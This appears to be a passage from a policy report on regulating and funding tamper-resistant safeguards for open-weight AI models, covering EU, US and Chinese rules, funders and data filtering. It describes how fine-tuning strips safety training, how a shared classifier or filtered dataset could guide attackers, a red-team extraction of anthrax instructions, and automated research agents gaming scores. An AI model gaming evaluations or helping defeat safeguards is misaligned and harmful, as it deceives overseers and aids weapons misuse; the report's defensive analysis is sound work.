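In July 2025 the EU completed a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that for open models the code puts more weight on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on them, because developers can hardly monitor these models after release. The paper cites a report that Mistral had committed to the code.

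The code's safety chapter also calls for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to requiring durable safety training. But "robust enough" is vague, and a developer can reply that fine-tuning defeats every known safeguard, so nobody could have done better. That reply would be much weaker if a closed lab had published a filter that worked on a very large model. Publication could therefore add to the pressure in Europe, because regulators could reasonably ask for more.

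### What an exemption does to a developer's choices

The legal definition of openness also affects what companies release. Qiu and colleagues model this as a game between a company that builds a general model and another that fine-tunes it for a particular use. They score openness from 0 (the developer never releases the model) to 1 (the weights, code and training data are public, with no limits on use). A regulator sets a threshold $\theta$, and the first company pays a penalty $p$ if its model scores below it.

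Opening a model costs the company subscription revenue and the work of documenting and releasing it. In return, the company gains some reputation and spends less on running servers. It is indifferent between staying closed and opening just enough to reach the threshold when

$$p = \theta\left(\delta + \frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_1} - \epsilon - c\right)\alpha_1$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the model's performance at release, $\alpha_1$ is its performance after fine-tuning, $\delta$ is the company's share of the revenue from a closed model, $\epsilon$ is the value of a good reputation, and $c$ is the cost of running the model. If the penalty is below this amount, the company keeps the model closed and pays the penalty.

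If we use invented values of 1 for both performance figures, 0.5 for $\delta$, 0.15 for $\epsilon$ and 0.01 for $c$, the formula becomes $p = 1.34\theta$, and the company's choices are as follows.

| Threshold | Penalty | Payoff if closed | Payoff at the threshold | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.22 | Stays closed and pays |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.22 | Opens up to the threshold |
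| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.11 | −0.18 | Does not release the model |

In the first row, the company pays the penalty and nothing else changes. In the last row, the regulator demands so much that nobody gets the model. Companies with strong models have more subscription revenue to lose, so they are the most likely to treat a penalty as a business expense. Qiu and colleagues suggest scaling penalties to features such as a model's performance.

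They leave safety risks out of the model and say that a regulator would have to consider them. But the same reasoning would apply to an exemption that developers earned with durable safeguards instead of openness. In the earlier invented example, a developer with free tools still lost $0.25 million by adopting a safeguard. If adoption also saved it $0.3 million in compliance work, the developer would come out ahead. The current exemption gives developers the same relief whether a model has a lot of virology knowledge or none.

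A stricter definition of openness could at least make filtering easier to check. Under Singapore's framework for generative AI, as Qiu and colleagues describe it, an open-source model is expected to come with the data needed to retrain it from scratch. Anyone could then search that data for dangerous papers. Few developers publish their training data now, and many would probably give up the "open-source" label rather than do so.

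### Testing in the United States

An executive order in early June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could review advanced models before release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told AI companies on 4 August that the framework exempted open-weight models, although the officials were considering whether to include such models. The government also kept the framework confidential. A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president in September to publish it, and Nolan (2026) reported critics' fear that the government was quietly deciding who would get a head start. Secrecy also hinders durable safeguards, because a developer outside the process cannot design a model to pass a test it has never seen.

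The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. At least four of the six publish some of their weights. But an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without anyone testing whether its model's safety training survives retraining. The accord also leaves out the strongest open-weight developers, which are Chinese.

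The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a more detailed proposal, would cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and sort their developers by size.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, with any risk assessments and their results |
| Large | Over $50 million and at least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year |
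| Very large | Over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Also have a licensed body judge whether the safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

The bill treats releasing a model's weights as a possible "substantial modification", so a company that had offered a model only on its own servers might have to reassess the risk before publishing the weights. That reassessment is the right time for a retraining test, but the bill leaves the content of assessments mostly to developers' frameworks and to regulations that a Commerce Department official would write. Those regulations could require the test. If they don't, a developer could comply by reporting only how its model behaves with its refusals intact.

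Fines would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a company that published its report a month late could owe about $30 million. That is far more than the likely cost of running a filter. But the fine would be for the missing report, so a developer could avoid it by honestly reporting that it had not filtered anything.

The computing threshold is also a problem for open models. Companies can save a great deal of computing by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, so a distilled model could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. The Commerce official could raise the threshold but not lower it, so more capable models would fall below it as training gets more efficient.

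The bill has sponsors from both parties but was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) outlines an OpenAI plan that would write recent state AI laws into federal law, override the states, and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models. Such a body could develop a standard retraining test and run it on every strong open model, including those whose developers did not request it.

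### The July 2026 dispute

American companies argued publicly over these questions in July 2026, after Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. US officials were considering sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distilling American models and might, according to reports, ban American companies from using Chinese open weights.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, argues against prohibiting open weights. It says open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models cheaply, keep control of their own data and avoid dependence on a few suppliers. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers cannot control released weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and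 that many outside researchers can find faults a closed company would miss. It calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" but does not commit its signatories to any safeguard.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. By early August, 235 companies had signed it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed a little late. Fortune (2026) met OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the day before the letter's date and reported that he made his opposition to a ban clear without quite stating it.

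Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, it published a statement in which Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

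Critics thought the company was protecting its business. White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety concerns to defend its closed models, according to Axios. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading companies shape the rules meant to restrain them and use those rules to keep competitors out. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that closed labs stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open ones.

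Amodei rejected a ban while admitting that it would shield American AI companies from competition, so the evidence does not support the claim that Anthropic wanted one. Anthropic has also backed rules that would bind itself. In Massachusetts it endorsed a bill with independent testing every six months and civil penalties, and OpenAI endorsed a milder version. But the same rules can be harder for open models to meet. A closed lab could pass a test with its filters and monitoring switched on, while an open model would have to pass on its weights alone. That difference fairly reflects the risk, and it would also help Anthropic sell Claude.

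Anthropic's critics have commercial interests too. Tom's Hardware pointed out that all the model developers among the first signatories already published weights. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and cloud companies rent those chips out. Commercial interests don't make either side's argument wrong, but they are a reason to prefer evidence from people with less to gain.

### Would open-weight developers trust the method?

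The dispute makes it harder for a closed lab to give its methods away. A company that has just signed a letter against restrictions may see a free filter from Anthropic as an attempt to make its model worse, or as the first step towards a law. The worry about a law is reasonable, because legislators can hardly require a method that does not exist. A developer that expects a mandate might therefore oppose the research itself.

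The first worry also has some basis. Anthropic decided against filtering for its own models, so an open-weight developer could ask why it should accept a loss that Anthropic refused. Anthropic could truthfully answer that it can rely on classifiers instead, but that would not reassure a company competing for the same laboratories.

Chinese developers have further reasons to be wary. In his statement, Amodei supports cutting off their access to chips and cracking down on their distillation, and describes the Chinese Communist Party as the most capable authoritarian threat. An engineer at Moonshot might well hesitate to tell a manager that the company should follow Anthropic's advice and remove text from its training data.

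Open-weight developers can check a filter more easily than most things a competitor might give them. A filter only removes documents, so the worst it can do is make a model less knowledgeable, and a developer can measure that by training two small models, one with the filter and one without. The list of dangerous topics is harder to check, since *Deep Ignorance* redacted its own list and a closed lab would probably do the same. An endorsement from an organisation that open-weight developers already trust would help with this. EleutherAI, whose researchers helped write *Deep Ignorance*, signed the July letter, which shows that an organisation can defend open weights and also want durable safeguards.

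### Barring Chinese models from federal work

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees proposed using the government's buying power. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open models, much as small telephone carriers once did on Huawei equipment. The report puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

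The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The Select Committee made a similar proposal earlier, after DeepSeek's rise, according to Gizmodo. A separate bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

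A rule based on nationality does not reward durable safeguards. Federal contractors could not use Kimi even if Moonshot filtered its training data perfectly, but they could use a model from an American developer that filtered nothing. The rule might also reduce the pressure on Chinese developers by removing some of the customers most likely to ask about security. It could protect federal agencies from hidden faults in Chinese models, which is a legitimate purpose, but it would not stop attackers from misusing downloaded copies.

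Another of the recommendations, an AI bill of materials, could be more useful. It would list the models inside a product, including any base model that someone had adapted and renamed. With these lists, a government could require contractors to use only base models that had passed a retraining test, whatever country the models came from.

The requirement would have to cover everything the developer releases. Otherwise the developer could sell the government a filtered model and publish an unfiltered one for everybody else. Federal agencies would then get a slightly less knowledgeable model with no gain in public safety. Agencies would also be paying for a benefit that goes mostly to other people, since nobody is likely to retrain the agencies' copies to make weapons. Purchasing departments are rarely asked to pay for public benefits of this kind, although governments normally do.

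### Private customers, clouds and hosting sites

Private customers have less reason to insist on durable safeguards. The House investigation looked at the use of Chinese open models by the home-rental company Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They used the models for tasks such as customer assistance and programming, and the report found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform well. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert whom Smalley quotes, expects companies to keep ignoring safety "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". Even customers that want durable safeguards mostly need them to protect against accidents.

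Insurers or courts could change that by holding companies accountable for the models they choose. Even then, a company would mostly worry about what its own chatbot does, and a companion filter would address that more cheaply.

Cloud providers have more power, because many businesses run open models on rented servers. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google all declined to offer models that failed a retraining test, the developer of a failing model would lose much of its access to business customers. But a cloud provider can monitor its own servers and close accounts, so, like a closed lab, it can deal with misuse without durable safety training. It would be turning away business to prevent misuse on other people's computers, and it would worry that its competitors would keep offering the model.

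Sites that host downloads are closest to the problem because attackers get their copies there. A site such as Hugging Face could require developers to state on a model's page whether they filtered dangerous text from its training data and how the model did after hostile retraining. This would only be paperwork, but it would show which developers hadn't answered, and rivals could see who had filtered. A site could also recommend tested models or list them first, which might reduce casual misuse, since many people take the most convenient model.

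Hosts' refusal to list untested models would be stronger but much easier to evade, because a developer can put its weights on another site or its own. It would also burden students and small research groups unless the rule applied only to the most capable models. Hugging Face, GitHub and the three big cloud providers all signed the July letter, in which they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They might still accept a voluntary label, since they also called for shared evaluation frameworks and rigorous benchmarking.

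### China's rules and the reach of everyone else's

The Chinese government has the most direct influence over the developers of the strongest open models. Özcan and colleagues report that China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. The measures focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities.

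China's regulators already expect some data filtering. Under a 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, companies were not to collect training text from any source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or harmful. The standard mainly covered subjects such as subversion, violence and discrimination, and a source can meet the 5% limit and still contain plenty of virology. But the standard is a precedent for regulating what goes into pretraining, so adding a category for pandemic pathogens would be a smaller step in China than in a country with no such rule.

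China may hesitate to take that step if it thinks restrictions would slow the spread of its models. According to the House report, the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Filtering a few subjects would probably do little to reduce the influence of Chinese models, because few foreign businesses choose a model for its knowledge of pathogens.

No single government can reach every developer. American law has little power over a company in Beijing that gives its weights away, and Europe could fine that company but not recall the copies. Amodei concluded that testing has to be global and thought China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, since an engineered pandemic would threaten it too. Global testing may need only a few governments, because matching rules in China, the EU and the United States would cover nearly all the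 companies now able to release a very strong open model, though one company elsewhere could still hold out.

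## Who could pay, and what would have to be shared

Testing rules would put more pressure on developers if a proven method existed for them to use. Closed labs, charities and governments could all pay for one. Charities and governments lack the ability to train a very large model, which closed labs and the biggest open-weight developers have. So the best arrangement is probably for a charity or government to provide most of the money, and for a lab to contribute computing time, a trained filter and some of its engineers' time.

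### What current funds support

Closed labs already pool some money for outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and since October 2023 they and several charities have supported a joint fund. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund's size at more than $10 million. The second round of grants, in December 2025, gave more than $5 million to 11 projects. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists topics including hacking by AI agents, protein-based biological threats and monitors for scheming AI. No project title mentions tamper resistance, though a grant to FAR.AI for measuring a "safety-adversary gap" might touch on it.

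The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a larger programme, the Alignment Project, with money from governments, companies and charities. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the total as £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The programme is about making AI systems do what people intend. Tamper resistance is a different problem, because it aims to stop a model from helping with a weapon even when the person retraining it intends that.

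The AI Security Institute's smaller Challenge Fund is a better fit. The institute's *Grants* page invites research on misuse and on attackers who bypass safeguards. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the fund is worth £5 million.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, spends far more than any of these. It committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It also gave FAR.AI $12 million to pass on to other researchers. The *FAR.AI Grant Program* includes a project that tests models against threats during training, which could cover harmful fine-tuning.

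| Programme | Who pays | Size | Connection to tamper resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Four labs and several charities | Over $10 million since 2023 | Not in any title from the latest round |
| Alignment Project | Governments, labs and charities | £27 million | Concerns AI that fails to do what people intend |
| AISI Challenge Fund | UK government | £5 million | Misuse and bypassed safeguards qualify |
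| FAR.AI grants | Coefficient Giving | $12 million | At least one project covers threats during training |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants | Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | No separate figure |

None of these programmes gives a total for tamper resistance. Judging by the projects they describe, it gets very little.

The typical grant is also too small for the most useful experiment, which would pretrain one large model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data for comparison. The AI Safety Fund's latest grants averaged about $450,000, close to the $476,000 contract that covered the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*. A large pretraining run costs about $40 million, so the whole fund would pay for only a quarter of one.

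### Comparing the payers

A single closed lab could start at once, because it has the chips, the training text and the staff. But it has little reason to pay unless its own benefit would exceed the full cost, which is Olson's condition for supplying a public good alone. It would also be judging its own method, and might publish less than others need. According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, companies keep quiet about pretraining because they don't want to help competitors and because they fear copyright lawsuits.

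Labs seem more willing to give services than money. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that the support includes computing, model access and technical help but no cash grants. OpenAI's half is worth about 18 times what it gave to the Alignment Project. Credits probably cost a lab less than their face value, since the price includes a profit. But credits for using a finished model would not help someone pretrain a new one, so a funder should ask for time on training chips.

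A fund shared by several labs spreads the cost and makes it harder for any one of them to control the research, but it still isn't independent of the industry. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, used to run the AI Safety Fund. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the labs' own Forum now manages the money.

The labs' motives for paying into shared funds may not extend to open-weight models. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, its vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said that no organisation would solve the hardest problems alone and that independent teams would complement the company's internal work (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). That is a good reason to fund research on keeping OpenAI's own systems under control, but a weaker reason to fund protection for other companies' models.

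Governments have a broader motive because they answer to the people an attack would harm. AISI is unusually well prepared to support this work because its researchers helped write *Deep Ignorance*. The October budget package gave AISI another £120 million, about $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but that money also has to cover testing and technical standards.

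AISI's grants have practical limits. The Challenge Fund pays up to £200,000 per project, or roughly $270,000, which is a little over half the cost of the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining. It normally pays monthly in arrears, so a small nonprofit would have to pay a large computing bill before AISI reimbursed it. The Alignment Project pays up to £1 million and can add computing credits. Amazon's cloud business supplied £5 million of these credits at the launch, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). In February 2026 AISI said a second round would open that summer, but a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

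Coefficient Giving could pay for a $40 million training run with about 4% of what it expects to commit this year. It approved one $10 million grant just 12 days after the first conversation. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new nonprofit research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*. But *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says Resolution will use its chips for small and medium experiments, with "no large training runs", so the organisation does not plan to run the experiment that filtering research most needs.

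Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, so a strong team with a good plan for testing a filter at scale could probably find funding. It would be harder to find a team that knows how to pretrain a very large model and doesn't already work for a company that does.

More money may soon come from people who grew rich from closed labs. Resolution predicts a large increase in donations through the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic's stock market listing. These donors don't need the research to pay for itself, so they could fund projects that a lab's finance department would reject. They may still want the lab to do well, which is a reason to have somebody else choose the testers.

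Open-weight developers could run the cheapest large test. Nvidia and Alibaba already pretrain big models, and applying a finished filter to the training data would raise the computing cost by less than 1%. A developer that ran the test would also be adopting the method. There would be no unfiltered version of the model to compare with, but outsiders could check whether the filtered model did worse in virology than in other sciences.

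The risk of spoiling an expensive run puts developers off, and a charity could insure them against it. If a run costs $40 million and has a 5% chance of failing because of the filter, full insurance would cost the charity $2 million on average, a twentieth of the cost of funding the run. The charity would still need to keep the other $38 million available, and the two sides would have to agree beforehand how to tell whether the filter had caused a failure.

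### What a small developer could use

Publishing a method can range from posting a paper to sending engineers. In the table below, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.

| What the payer shares | What a small developer could do with it | Main hazard or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Decide whether the method is worth trying | A full list of dangerous topics would help attackers |
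| Code | Skip much of the engineering, but still collect its own examples | Little, if the topic lists are left out |
| Trained classifier | Filter its own training text straight away | The classifier also finds dangerous text |
| Filtered data | Pretrain without running a filter | Comparison with the original shows what is missing |
| Model checkpoint | Fine-tune a protected model for its own customers | The payer gives away a product and cannot recall it |
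| Computing time | Pretrain a small test model or attack its current one | The help stops when the credits run out |
| Engineers' help | Adapt a filter to another language and fix mistakes | Competitors may not want each other's staff inside |

Many small developers only fine-tune someone else's base model, so a paper, a classifier or a filtered dataset would be almost useless to them. Only a checkpoint would protect their models directly, and it would have to be about as good as the free models they use now. The *Deep Ignorance* checkpoints are not as good as those models.

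A company that pretrains its own modest models would benefit most from the classifier. With only the paper, it would have to build one itself, and it may lack the expertise.

But a classifier that recognises dangerous text can also be used to search for it. Someone could run it over a public collection of web pages and keep the highest-scoring ones. Those pages would be good material for retraining a filtered model, and finding suitable text may be the hardest part of that attack. Publishing the classifier could therefore weaken the filter's protection.

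Filtered data has a similar problem if the original collection is public, because anyone can compare the two versions and list the missing documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, the word list flagged about 8% of 410 million documents, or roughly 33 million. Only about 11% of the flagged documents in the team's sample contained worrying material, which would be about 3.6 million overall. An attacker would therefore have to search through about nine flagged documents, on average, to find one with that material. A perfect filter would remove only the 3.6 million, so everything on the attacker's list would be worrying material. Making a filter more accurate would help honest developers, but it would also make the list of missing documents more useful to an attacker.

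Withholding the classifier gives limited protection, because a skilled attacker could build one with a free language model, as O'Brien's team did. It would still stop people without those skills. A lab could also keep the classifier on its own servers and let developers submit documents, but that would reveal their training data to a competitor. A better compromise is to verify the identities of the companies that pretrain popular base models and give them copies. There are few enough for this to be practical, although an American lab might find it politically hard to include Chinese companies.

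*Deep Ignorance* avoided most of this dilemma. EleutherAI explains that the team could be fairly open because its data and tests covered "proxy" knowledge, which is related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. The team released its models as well as its methods, which allowed Rosati and colleagues to find a weakness in the original tests. A project that filtered the most dangerous material, rather than a proxy for it, could not publish nearly as much. *Deep Ignorance* also depended on donated computing. The cloud company CoreWeave gave chips for developing the filters, and the team ran its tampering experiments on Isambard, a British computing cluster.

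### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic faced that restriction when it built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. It worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure setting, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see it.

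Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, but it couldn't show NNSA its users' conversations, and NNSA couldn't share classified ones. So Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA's examples, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA for checking. The classifier labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly, catching 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagging none of the harmless ones.

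Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves few harmless ones for measuring false alarms. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would have about a 9% chance of making no mistakes on those 80. A data filter with the same error rate would remove 12 million of 400 million harmless documents.

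The classifier did raise false alarms on real conversations. When the Middle East was in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

Anthropic said it would share its approach to nuclear-risk classifiers through the Frontier Model Forum, as a blueprint for other developers to use with NNSA. The Forum lists nuclear risk among its areas of work, but it's unclear whether any other developer has built or used such a classifier.

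Even if other closed labs have copied the approach, it would not transfer easily to open-weight developers. Anthropic designed the classifier to watch conversations on its own servers, and filtering pretraining text would need a version trained on documents. The approach also depends on a partnership with an American nuclear weapons agency, which Moonshot or DeepSeek could hardly get. The easiest part to transfer is the use of artificial examples, which let two organisations test a classifier without showing each other their secrets. A lab and an open-weight developer could do the same, with the developer writing sample documents instead of handing over its training data.

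### Automated research lowers only part of the price

AI systems can now do some alignment research, which could make it cheaper to fund. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned teams of five Claude agents to reduce faults such as deception and flattery in small open models. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

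They also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, plus the cost of chips, while one researcher's full eight hours cost $1,200. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

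In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally uses. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's score and a perfect one, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. For comparison, alignment training for Tülu 3, an open model, used about 300,000 pairs of answers.

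This is good evidence that aligning a model can be cheap, at least for faults that researchers can already measure. It isn't evidence of tamper resistance, because nobody tried to retrain the improved model on harmful examples. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not even test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The new examples were also meant to change how the model behaved, not to remove knowledge. If 2,400 examples can improve a model's behaviour that much, a similar number of bad ones might well undo the improvement. Qi and colleagues needed only 100 bad examples to undo the safety training of a much weaker model.

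Automated research on tamper resistance would also need far more computing, because scoring a method means attacking the model. *TamperBench* used nine attacks with 40 settings each, for 360 runs per model. If each run took half an hour on one chip, testing 150 methods would take 27,000 chip-hours, more than the 15,600 needed to pretrain one *Deep Ignorance* model. Testing each new data filter would also require pretraining a new model. Automating the research would save a funder money on salaries, but most of the cost is computing, so a lab's spare chips would become a more valuable contribution.

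Agents may also learn to score well without solving the problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. An agent working on tamper resistance could game the test without breaking any rule. If it were rewarded when a model survived a short attack, it might rewrite the weights in one of the slower-learning forms that Rosati and colleagues described, which an attacker could reverse with almost no effort.

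### What a funder could require

A funder should therefore choose the testers and pay them directly. The testers should design their attacks after the researchers have finished the method, look for the form of the weights that learns fastest, and publish the results even if the method fails. AISI has people with the right skills. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts using a custom algorithm to get anthrax instructions from a chatbot that had refused to give them. But AISI helped write *Deep Ignorance*, so a different group should test a filter based on that work.

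The funder could also require a named open-weight developer to join before the research begins. The developer would state what it could accept, for example a loss of no more than one point on a general knowledge test and no more than 1% extra computing. If the method met those limits and passed the outside tests, the developer would use it in its next base model. The researchers would then know their targets and be less likely to produce a method that no company wants.

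A funder could tie payment to progress. AISI already ties its grants to milestones, and $52 million of Resolution's grant depends on its hiring and computing needs. The funder could hold back a third of the money until the developer had released a protected model or explained publicly why it would not. The researchers should not lose that money if their method met the agreed limits but the developer backed out.

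The contract should also settle who gets the classifier and who may see the list of topics, since researchers and companies will find it harder to agree once the filter exists. If a closed lab asks for outside money, the funder could borrow AISI's condition that the research would not happen without the funding. If no developer will try a method even when someone else covers the cost and the risk, the funder should probably spend the money on something that doesn't depend on adoption.
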